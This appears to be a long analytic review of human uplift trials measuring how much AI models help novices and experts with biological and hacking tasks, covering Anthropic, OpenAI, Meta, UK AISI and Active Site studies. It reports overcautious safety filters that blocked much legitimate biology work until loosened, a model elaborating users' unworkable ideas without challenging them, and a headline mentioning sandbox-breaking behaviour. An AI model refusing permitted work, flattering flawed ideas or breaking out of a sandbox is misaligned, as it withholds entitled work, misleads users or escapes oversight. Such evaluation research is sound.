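The most quoted of the other findings is that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting dual-use information, which is useful both for legitimate research and for causing harm. Scale AI's own summary of the trial repeats it, as does *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary.

The figures on difficulty with safety filters come from short reflections that participants wrote after each task, not from a survey question. A language model searched these reflections for complaints about the filters and flagged them in 10.4% of cases. The other 89.6% showed no sign of difficulty, but they would include people who ran into a refusal and did not mention it.

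The automated reading of the notes was also unreliable. It recorded refusals by a model in 24.7% of cases in the model group and 22.1% in the control group, which had no model. The model group's percentages are all consistent with 77 cases, more than the 57 people in the trial, so each case is probably one person's notes on one set of tasks.

*Novice Uplift?*, a personal blog post drafted with the help of AI models, objects that most of the tasks were too harmless to trigger safeguards. The post is a weak source, but its objection has some merit because the virology test deliberately leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The writer goes too far in treating Long-Form Virology as the only sensitive task, given how the pathogen test was put together. On Long-Form Virology, two of the four models that the researchers tested on their own refused most or all of the requests.

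Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in realistic situations. The notes support a narrower claim, that safeguards seldom hindered people asking technical questions with legitimate uses. The researchers also suggest that plausible but wrong answers would deter attackers better than refusals, but the trial did not test this.

### Is 17% too low to matter?

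*Novice Uplift?* also argues that the novices achieved little despite the multiplier. Even with models, they were wrong about five times out of six. Novices in both groups were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time in the model group and about 35% in the control group.

Zhang and colleagues answer this by comparing the novices with experts, who scored between 0.222 and 0.325 on the three tests above. Low scores therefore partly reflect very hard questions and strict marking, and a score of 17% need not mean that the novices learned nothing useful. The comparison is weaker evidence of what the novices could do next, because an expert's skill extends well beyond a test score. A virologist who gets a question wrong in half an hour can go back to the laboratory, try something else, ask a colleague and recognise a bad result, while a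 novice may be able to do none of these.

### Answering questions is not planning an attack

A test question describes the problem and usually lists the possible answers, so it leaves out part of what an attacker would have to do. One control participant found it easier to eliminate wrong choices than to look for the right one. A participant in the model group asked for a procedure and then compared it with the listed choices. A real attacker has no such list and may not know that the problem exists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore treats the virology test as a measure of relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

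In other ways the tests are harder than real life. A real attacker can try again, and the tests give zero to an answer that misses one statement out of seven, even though most of it is useful.

UK AISI found a gain similar in size to the trial's on a task much closer to misuse than choosing statements from a list. It asked non-experts to write plans for a difficult virology procedure. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that those with models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan as those with only the internet, and that the institute tested this in a real laboratory. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that models are now up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments.

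Carrying out a plan in the laboratory is different from writing one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) found no significant gain from models when novices attempted a whole sequence of laboratory tasks by hand. Scale AI says it kept its own trial on the computer to limit the potential for harm. Zhang and colleagues call the step to the laboratory an urgent open question, which is in tension with their suggestion that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge. Troubleshooting questions touch on such knowledge, but a written answer can't show whether somebody has the skill to use it.

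### Did the novices understand their answers?

Many participants seem to have passed on what the models told them. In 80.5% of cases in the model group, the notes showed somebody asking a model for the final answer. Notes written with a model averaged 92 words, compared with 41 for notes written without one, and contained more step-by-step lists. Zhang and colleagues infer from this that people were often pasting in text a model had written. One participant in the pathogen test wrote that it felt more like finding answers than learning the principles behind them.

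The researchers see this deference as mostly a strength because it went with higher scores. They also note that it was incomplete, since most participants made some attempt at verification. If every novice had copied the best model, the group would have matched its scores, but the group scored only about half as high on molecular biology.

A person can follow correct instructions without knowing why they work. Understanding matters when an instruction is wrong or the result differs from the model's description, because the person has to notice the problem and find its cause. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. The results of OpenAI's 2024 trial hinted at this too, although its experts also had a model with fewer refusals. The trial by Zhang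 and colleagues had no such middle group, so it may have missed the people whom models help most.

### A small trial in which the model did not help

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT and a co-founder of SecureBio, tested whether a model could help people recognise a danger that nobody had yet described in public (*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, 2025). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) A report on the risks of a hypothetical kind of engineered organism was due out in December 2024. Before it appeared, Esvelt gave twelve people with graduate training in biology an hour to predict what would happen if someone created and released the organism. Ten had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two had only web search.

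The group with the model averaged 28.5 points out of 100, and the control group without it averaged 43.5. An old magazine article on a related subject scored 36 under the same marking scheme. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and with only two people in the control group, it was very unlikely to be. The transcripts are more informative than the averages. They show that the model's output included the false claim that the organism would be unable to grow, and that most participants believed it.

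Esvelt then questioned the model himself, trying not to give away the answer, and its summary of that conversation scored 80.2. A smaller model questioned the same way scored 5. He concluded that a model may be able to reason about a new threat with someone who already knows of it long before it can reveal that threat to an expert who doesn't, and longer still before it can reveal it to an untrained person. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned the scores, and Esvelt could not rule out that he had given hints, so he presents the work as a case study.

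Esvelt's result is compatible with the gains Zhang and colleagues found. His participants were biologists who used an older model for one hour and needed an answer that was not yet public, whereas the novices in the larger trial mostly answered questions that specialists already knew how to answer. A developer with advance warning of the report also ran an even smaller pilot on the same problem, and its model seems not to have revealed the danger to experts who did not already know of it.

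## What have AI developers' own trials found, and what did they decide?

The companies that build the most capable models decide for themselves how much protection each model needs, and some run human trials to inform that decision. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published more of these trials than its rivals. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a table comparing seven developers, lists one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. But OpenAI had tested people with GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, and Meta had tested them with Llama 3, so the table apparently covers only the newest models at the time.

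### Two days to write a plan

Anthropic gave an early result in March 2025, in a post called *Progress from our Frontier Red Team*. Novices planning a biological attack did somewhat better with Claude than with the internet alone, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Two months later, Anthropic published detailed figures for a trial of this kind in the system card for Claude Opus 4. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, including its safety tests.)

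Anthropic hired 8 to 10 people for each group through two contractors. They had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the model group also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

The control group averaged 25%, plus or minus 13 points. People with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, plus or minus 13, and people with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, averaged 42%, plus or minus 11. Anthropic divided these averages by the control group's and reported uplifts of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released earlier in the year, had an uplift of 1.53 times under Deloitte's updated rubric.

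These ratios compare participants' scores, not their success rates. Every participant made at least one critical error, so the trial does not show that people with Opus 4 were 2.53 times as likely to produce a workable plan.

Anthropic had set two thresholds for judging the result, based on its analysis of the threat. An uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, while an uplift of 5 times or more, or a gain of 0.8 in the raw score, would add significant risk. But the control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score in the group using the model would have meant an uplift of only 4 times and a gain of 0.75, both below the upper threshold.

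The Opus 4 group would have reached the lower threshold with an average score of 70%, seven points more than it got. The groups were too small to show whether the model's uplift was above or below that threshold. The published ranges for the two groups' true averages are consistent with an uplift as low as 1.3 times (38% for the control group and 50% for the Opus 4 group) or as high as 6.3 times (12% and 76%).

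In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic presented its results as an important update to RAND's trial, which it said had a similar design. Newer models probably account for much of the difference in results, but Anthropic's trial also gave participants two days rather than seven weeks and used models without safeguards. Either change could have made a model look more useful, so the comparison cannot show how much the models had improved.

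### "Unable to rule out"

Anthropic launched Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, even though the model stayed below the company's own line for acceptable risk. It did so under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments from 2023 to add protections when models reach certain levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. The relevant threshold, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, called the launch the policy's first real test.

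Anthropic explained the reasoning in its card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. Most of its tests are "rule-out" tests, in which a low score shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A high score means only that the test can't rule the ability out. "Rule-in" tests have a higher bar and are meant to provide positive evidence of danger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision by weighing all the evidence together, rather than relying on any single test.

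The evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. It scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology tasks that it did alone, where a score above 0.80 counted as evidence of danger. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model for three days and reported substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and well below the 27 that would have raised concern. Anthropic judged the plan-writing result close enough to its threshold that it was "unable to rule out ASL-3".

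Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, asked whether the tests supported Anthropic's decision. The tests do not show that Opus 4 could take a novice all the way to a weapon, and the plans in the trial suggest that it could not. But the tests do support the weaker claim that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule this out, which is all that its policy required.

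This is a better way to use a small trial than treating it as proof of safety, as RAND's newsletter did. But a trial with ten people in each group can rarely rule anything out, so a developer that applied the reasoning strictly would add protections almost regardless of the result. The decision then depends more on where the threshold is set and on the judgement of the people in charge than on the trial.

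Precaution also hinders legitimate work, because the protections include automated filters that block questions and answers that look dangerous. By August 2026 these were stopping so much legitimate work on Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The filters still barred dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology.

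Its November successor, Fable 5.2, had about 40% fewer biology blocks than its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. Approved organisations can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before.

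### Trials with trained biologists

Anthropic's next threshold, ASL-4, concerned a stronger attacker, a state programme with moderate resources, so the company began testing people with more training. In the trial for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, participants with doctoral-level expertise wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Ten could use the model and eleven could use only the internet.

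Anthropic had registered in advance two results that would count as an important signal: an uplift of more than 2 times, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures per protocol, out of a possible 18. The group using Opus 4.5 met neither threshold. It scored 0.668 out of 1, which was 1.97 times the control group's average, and averaged 5.8 critical failures.

The uplift ratio of 1.97 fell just short of the threshold of 2. With a model-group score of 0.668, that ratio implies that the control group averaged about 0.34. The model group's average had to rise by only about 0.01 to reach the threshold, which would have happened if one of its ten members had earned another tenth of the available marks. It is hard to see why anyone who would worry about a ratio of 2.01 should be reassured by 1.97. Anthropic did not treat the threshold as decisive and concluded from all its tests that Opus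 4.5 did not need ASL-4 protections.

The ratio also depended on the time allowed, which was two days in the earlier trial of Opus 4 and four in the Opus 4.5 trial. Anthropic rightly calculated each model's uplift from the control group in its own trial. The scores imply that control groups averaged about 0.27 in two days and about 0.34 in four, so the ratio rose only from 1.82 to 1.97. The difference in average scores between participants with and without the model grew much more, from about 0.22 to about 0.33.

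The next trial used a similar task to test Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected users in April 2026. Anthropic recruited biologists with doctorates but no expertise in biological weapons and gave them 16 hours over three days to work on the task.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial, four days) | 10 | 5.6 |
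| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Six more biologists formed the control group. The protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than theirs, but none was complete. The best had two critical failures, either of which would have ruined the procedure, and the best protocol written with Opus 4.6 also had two. Opus 4.6 did worse on average than the older Opus 4.5, which shows how much the results can change with groups of only ten people and a different timetable. The figure for Opus 4.5 also differs between Anthropic's reports, with 5.8 failures in the original card and 5.6 in the later one.

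The average scores are less certain than the counts of failures. Anthropic shows the averages in a graph but does not state them in the text, and two summaries of the card differ. One gives 0.64 for the model group and 0.37 for the control group, while the other gives 0.27 for the control group. The uplift would be about 1.7 times with 0.37 and about 2.4 times with 0.27. The 2-times threshold that Anthropic had registered for Opus 4.5 falls between the two.

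Anthropic also changed the other threshold. For Opus 4.5, the model group had to average fewer than 4.5 critical failures for the result to count as an important signal. For Mythos Preview, it had to average fewer than 1.8 for the result to be notable. An average of 4.3 would have been an important signal in November 2025 but fell well short of notable in April 2026. Anthropic had warned that it might revise the threshold, which it considered highly conservative, and a protocol with four critical failures is a weak sign of danger. But changing the threshold between models makes it difficult for outsiders to tell whether the danger is growing.

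### When the control group disappears

By then Anthropic had also replaced its thresholds. The new CB-1 threshold covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making known chemical or biological weapons, and is close to the biological part of ASL-3. CB-2 covers significant help to threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, in making new weapons that could cause far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview crossed CB-1, but applied the protections anyway.

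This changed the purpose of the human trials. Once a developer treats every new model as able to help with known weapons, it no longer needs a comparison with internet search to decide on those protections. It is still an open question whether a model can help invent new weapons, and a control group with a search engine is less useful for answering that.

Anthropic ran a second trial of Mythos Preview, in which ten biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological event. The model's system card mentions no control group. Outside experts instead judged how much the model had contributed to each plan and whether the plan would work. No plan rated highly on both. The experts also found that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it.

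Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to question Mythos Preview directly and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant that it saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Several evaluators thought that the model helped most where the user knew least, though one cautioned that people find it harder to spot errors outside their own field. A trial with a control group and blind grading would help to show whether the model gave these users more help or they missed more of its errors, which their own ratings cannot show.

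Later decisions on CB-2 were closer. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. This is close to the wording of CB-2, so the decision depended on what counts as "significant" and how severe the resulting weapon would be. Anthropic had written in April that, on a very literal reading, many models met the definition because they made researchers more productive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated version of the threshold.

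MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next model, found that the decision rested mostly on the model's failures in tests run by people, such as poor strategic judgement and weak ideas. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also placed that model above CB-1 and below CB-2, on the grounds that it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

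The card for Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, still reports trials with human participants. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from two scenarios with 16 participants each. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. In the two scenarios, 13 and 14 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16-hour limit without the model.

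The graders' estimate implies that Mythos 5.2 made people about 7.5 times as fast, and Opus 5.5 about 4 times, assuming an eight-hour working day. These would be very large gains, but they rest on opinions about what would have happened without the model, and the results Mowshowitz quotes include no group that worked without it. Such opinions can be badly wrong, as one of RAND's teams found when experts marked its plan.

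The table sets out which of these trials compared people with and without a model.

| Model | Participants | Task | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 8–10 per group | Plan for acquiring a weapon | Internet only |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 10 with the model, 11 without | Virology protocol | Internet only |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 12 with the model, 6 without | Virology protocol | Internet only |
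| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 10 | Plan for a catastrophic event | Experts' judgement |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | 16 per scenario | Two research scenarios | Graders' estimates of time saved |

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2 but asked what higher number would have meant that it did. He also doubted that the method would detect when a model did cross it. Both complaints seem fair. For the 2025 trials, Anthropic stated in advance what score would worry it, even if the thresholds were sometimes badly placed, but it is much harder to say in advance how many days of saved work would be too many.

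### OpenAI's decision about ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision in July 2025, apparently without a trial of this kind. It had just released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, classes a model as High in biology and chemistry if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats. *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI treated the model as High although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

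The human evidence behind this was indirect. OpenAI had tested the model's knowledge with written questions about biology and compared some of its scores with those of scientists. It did not report comparing novices with and without ChatGPT agent, although the threshold concerns that difference. Its 2024 trials used much weaker models, and the participants had university training in biology.

OpenAI's decision to rate ChatGPT agent High was still reasonable. A trial takes months to organise, and a company that waits for one must either delay the release or release without protections. Anthropic faces time pressure even when it does run trials, so it tests people on an early version of a model. It thought the version of Sonnet 4 it had tested was probably less capable than the one it released. But ChatGPT agent's High rating reflects OpenAI's judgement that uplift had become plausible, not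 a measurement of uplift.

### Meta's trials, and the shortage of evidence on hacking

A mistaken finding of safety in Meta's 2024 trials of Llama 3 would be harder to correct than one about Claude or ChatGPT. Llama 3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so Meta cannot add safeguards to copies that people already have.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a trial in which pairs of people had six hours to plan a fictional chemical or biological attack. Some pairs had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control pairs used the internet, and the rest also had Llama 3 with web search, tools for running code and a collection of scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans and discussed them before settling on final scores. Meta found no significant gain from either of the two model sizes or for either type of weapon,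 and concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk.

Meta stated that it had calculated beforehand how many participants it needed. But it published neither the number of teams nor their scores, so outsiders cannot work out how large a gain the trial might have missed. This makes the result harder to interpret than that of RAND, which published every team's score.

Wan, Nikolich and colleagues (2024), also at Meta, report a hacking trial in *CyberSecEval 3* with 62 Meta employees, half of whom had experience in offensive security. Each attempted a simulated attack on a computer network using only the internet, then a different attack of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3. With the model, the novices completed about a fifth more stages and the experts completed slightly fewer, but neither change was statistically significant.

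Comparing each person's two attempts controls for the differences in skill that complicated RAND's trial. But everyone worked without the model first, so the novices may have improved from an hour's practice. They may also have been tired during the second attempt, which would hide a benefit. Wan and colleagues could have separated these effects from the model's by having half the participants start with Llama 3. RAND's later hacking trial avoided the problem by assigning people to groups at random.

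Anthropic's more recent hacking tests mostly have no human participants. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic counted how many security puzzles the model solved on its own. Human experts estimated the puzzles' difficulty, and Anthropic described those estimates as very rough. Its policy at the time had no capability threshold for hacking because the company was unsure whether a single cyberattack could cause a catastrophe, which it defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths.

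Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. This shows progress from one model to the next, but not how many of the vulnerabilities a person with a search engine and ordinary security tools would have found.

The change makes sense because a hacking model can carry out much of the attack itself. In biology, somebody has to do the laboratory work, so a person's ability to use the model's advice always matters. A hacking model may write and run the code, so a trial of people asking it questions would miss most of the danger. By then, Anthropic had disrupted an espionage campaign that it believed was state-sponsored and partly automated with AI. Such a case is better evidence of real misuse than a laboratory exercise, but without a control group it can't show how much the attackers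 gained over their usual methods.

### Do developers understate the danger or exaggerate it?

Developers have an interest in finding their products safe. Anthropic reduces this conflict of interest by having Deloitte mark some of its trials and hiring participants through outside firms, but it still chooses the tasks, sets the thresholds and makes the final decision. The rubrics are private because a marking scheme for a biological attack would be useful to an attacker. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested Opus 4.5 before its release. Their tests provide some independent evidence about the model but do not replicate the human trials.

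Critics also accuse the companies of exaggerating the risks. Warnings about dangerous capabilities can serve as advertising and support rules that burden competitors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to Anthropic's report of the espionage campaign by accusing the company of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta was a leading publisher of open models, so he had an interest in the dispute too.

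Anthropic said in September 2025 that it was not trying to be alarmist and acknowledged that its own staff disagreed about the size of the risk. Its trial design does tend to produce large figures, because participants use a model without safeguards, which ordinary customers never see, and the results are reported as ratios to a low control score. "2.53 times" sounds more alarming than a statement that nobody in the trial avoided a critical failure. But the cards' conclusions are more restrained, and Anthropic has repeatedly decided that its models fall short of CB-2, which a company trying to inflate the danger would have little reason to do.

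The more serious weakness is that outsiders are becoming less able to check either accusation. In the 2025 trials, they could compare two groups and dispute where the threshold should be. For Mythos 5.2, they must rely on estimates from graders and from people who had just used the model. If a few of the 16 participants in each scenario had worked with only the internet, their reports would have tested the claim that the task was impossible without Claude.

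## Does the advantage carry over to a physical laboratory?

Novices with language models beat novices with search on most computer-based tasks, but in the largest public laboratory trial, run in the summer of 2025, they were no more likely to finish the work. Some people concluded that laboratory work depends on practical skill that a chatbot can't teach, while others thought the models of the time were not good enough. A later study of the participants' notebooks and chats found that many had chosen the wrong materials before they began the hands-on work.

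### Eight weeks at the bench

Hong and colleagues ran the trial for Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About 80% were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so many of these novices knew some biology.

Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours). They had five harmless tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid accurately, keeping cells alive and growing (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of genetic material in a sample. Cell culture, joining DNA and producing the virus were the "core" tasks, which together model a longer virology workflow. Hong and colleagues kept the tasks separate and used unrelated materials in each, so that nobody could combine the results into something dangerous.

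Participants received a goal for each task and had to find a method themselves, pick the right items from a stock list that also contained irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked, but nobody gave them technical help.

The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers. A firewall blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. The 77 people in the model group had the same resources and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to a group.

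Marking was more objective than in the written trials. Two couriers collected the participants' samples and mixed the two groups' together, and scientists measured them blind. Success in cell culture, for instance, depended on the number of cells and the proportion still alive. Four people in the control group admitted occasionally using AI tools, but excluding these people did not change any conclusions.

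### Nine people finished

The trial's preregistered main measure was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. Four people in the model group and five in the control group did so. The table shows this result and the success rates for the separate tasks, most of which come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's plain-language account, published by Active Site.

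| Task | Control group | Model group |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Joining pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The main result was far from statistically significant (p = 0.759). So few participants succeeded that one or two lucky ones could change how the groups compare. Two more successes in the model group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the control group's.

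### What the trial could have missed

The success rate in the model group was 0.79 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with language models cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times the control rate, so they can't show that the models had no effect.

The trial was imprecise because far fewer people succeeded than its designers had expected. Hong and colleagues used pilot simulations to estimate the success rate for each of the three core tasks, then combined these into an expected rate for all three. From this, they calculated that about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

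| Measure | Planned, control | Planned, model | Observed, control | Observed, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Joining pieces of DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The planners' forecast for cell culture was close, at least for the control group, but they expected more than three times as many people to succeed at joining DNA as actually did. They also expected the models to help most with joining DNA, the only task on which the model group did worse than the control group.

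At the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would raise the success rate to about 12%, and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which would raise it to about 17%. Roughly two in three trials like this one would therefore fail to detect a near-doubling of novices' chances of finishing. By a standard calculation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting that effect would have needed more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had.

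The trial did give strong evidence against a very large effect. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the median forecasts were that 12% of the control group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. If 27% of novices with these models could have finished, four or fewer of the 77 in the model group would succeed only about once in a million trials. The mid-2025 models clearly fell short of what most forecasters expected, though the size of any benefit remains uncertain.

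The forecasters included 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The superforecasters' median predictions were the closest, at 8% for the control group and 16% for the model group. The virologists' were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between these small groups of forecasters are noisy.

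The virologists may have misjudged the models' effect less than they misjudged the novices' ability. Their two medians imply that a model makes a novice about 1.3 times as likely to finish. That is a much smaller gain than the median forecaster expected, and it is close to an estimate Hong and colleagues later made from all the trial's data.

### Evidence for a smaller benefit

Cell culture gave the clearest sign that the models helped. In the model group, 53 people succeeded, compared with 42 in the control group. The one-sided p-value was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% with a model and 62.5% without, and the p-value fell to 0.025.

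There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the lower p-value. First, people who kept attending may differ from those who gave up, and if the models influenced who stayed, the comparison is no longer fully randomised. Second, Hong and colleagues tested four tasks without correcting for the number of tests, arguing that each task reflects a different skill and that a correction would be too strict. OpenAI did correct for multiple tests in 2024, and its Bonferroni method would lower a 5% threshold to 1.25% for four tests, which the cell culture result doesn't meet.

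The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts. The average covers how long each person went without succeeding before the trial ended, including people who never succeeded. Some of the six-day difference therefore comes from more people in the model group succeeding, and a successful person with a model did not necessarily finish six days before a successful person without one.

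To get a more precise estimate, the researchers combined all five tasks in a single statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range if the statistical model's assumptions hold. They also estimated an 85.5% probability that access helps at all.

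This estimate uses the data better than the main result does, but the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had finished. It also assumes that a model's help with one task is a guide to its help with others. For the three core tasks together, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the method gave 1.32 because it put little weight on a difference of one person and drew on results from the tasks where more people succeeded. That is reasonable if the models were about as useful for joining DNA as for cell culture. If their advice on DNA was much worse, 1.32 is too high for the models the participants used.

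Hong and colleagues put the likely upper limit on how much the models helped with a typical task at 2.62, but this does not establish whether a gain of that size would change the risk of an attack.

Participants with models also got further through the tasks. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, all but the final step of joining DNA, the share of participants who reached the step was larger in the model group. (Active Site's plain-language account counts 16 of 17 steps, apparently because it divided the tasks differently.) This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the last step of a task has also passed all the earlier ones, so a few extra people starting a task can put a group ahead at every step.

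A separate analysis compared the furthest step each person reached. For each task, the estimated probability that access to models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. The results are consistent with a modest benefit, mostly in getting started and completing the early steps. Some people who did not finish might have done so with more than eight weeks, but the trial cannot show how many.

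### Did people use the models well?

Participants in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their cells or equipment. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the model group rated it above any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the control group grew more confident that a model would have helped them, while people who had one grew less confident that it was helping.

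A co-author of the trial at METR thinks that results like these may understate what a model can do for a real attacker, because many participants were slow to learn how to use it. This is a fair concern, but the trial offers little support for the idea that more use would have produced better results. Among participants with models, neither the amount of text exchanged nor the number of images uploaded predicted success in cell culture. These measures don't capture the quality of participants' questions, which may matter more.

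The researchers also found no sign that models helped people more if they had more biology experience. This is only weak evidence against the suggestion that people with some university biology gain most from a model, because the analysis covered only cell culture, for which almost all the necessary information is on the internet, and a trial of this size would easily miss such a difference.

Several conditions in the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so the trial did not test whether a novice could obtain supplies or set up a workplace. They did not have to combine the tasks into a complete project, and the DNA task was simpler than real work of the same kind. Other conditions made success harder, because participants worked alone and the trial barred them from asking anyone for help online,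 which an attacker might do.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

A much smaller laboratory trial took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre in New Mexico. OpenAI, which provided the models, had decided that written tests were not enough because someone may be able to describe a laboratory technique without being able to carry it out on real samples. It also hoped that a model able to see and speak would help, because a user could show it the equipment instead of describing it.

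In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues describe a pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. The task was a routine piece of genetic engineering with harmless bacteria. It took three days, and each day's work depended on the previous day's. Participants could attempt it twice.

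| Result | Control group | Model group |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

All three rows favour the model group, but by only one or two people. If the model gave no help, chance alone would still produce a first-attempt gap of two or more people in that group's favour about one time in four, and a gap like the one in the confirmed results about half the time. An expert helped participants in either group to continue when they got stuck, so some of the successes reflect human help that a novice working alone would not have. Romero-Severson and colleagues said the study was too small to give statistically significant results and described it as consistent with uplift.

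Los Alamos National Laboratory was more confident in its own summary, writing that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". The pilot showed some ways people used AI, but it did not establish that the AI made them more skilled.

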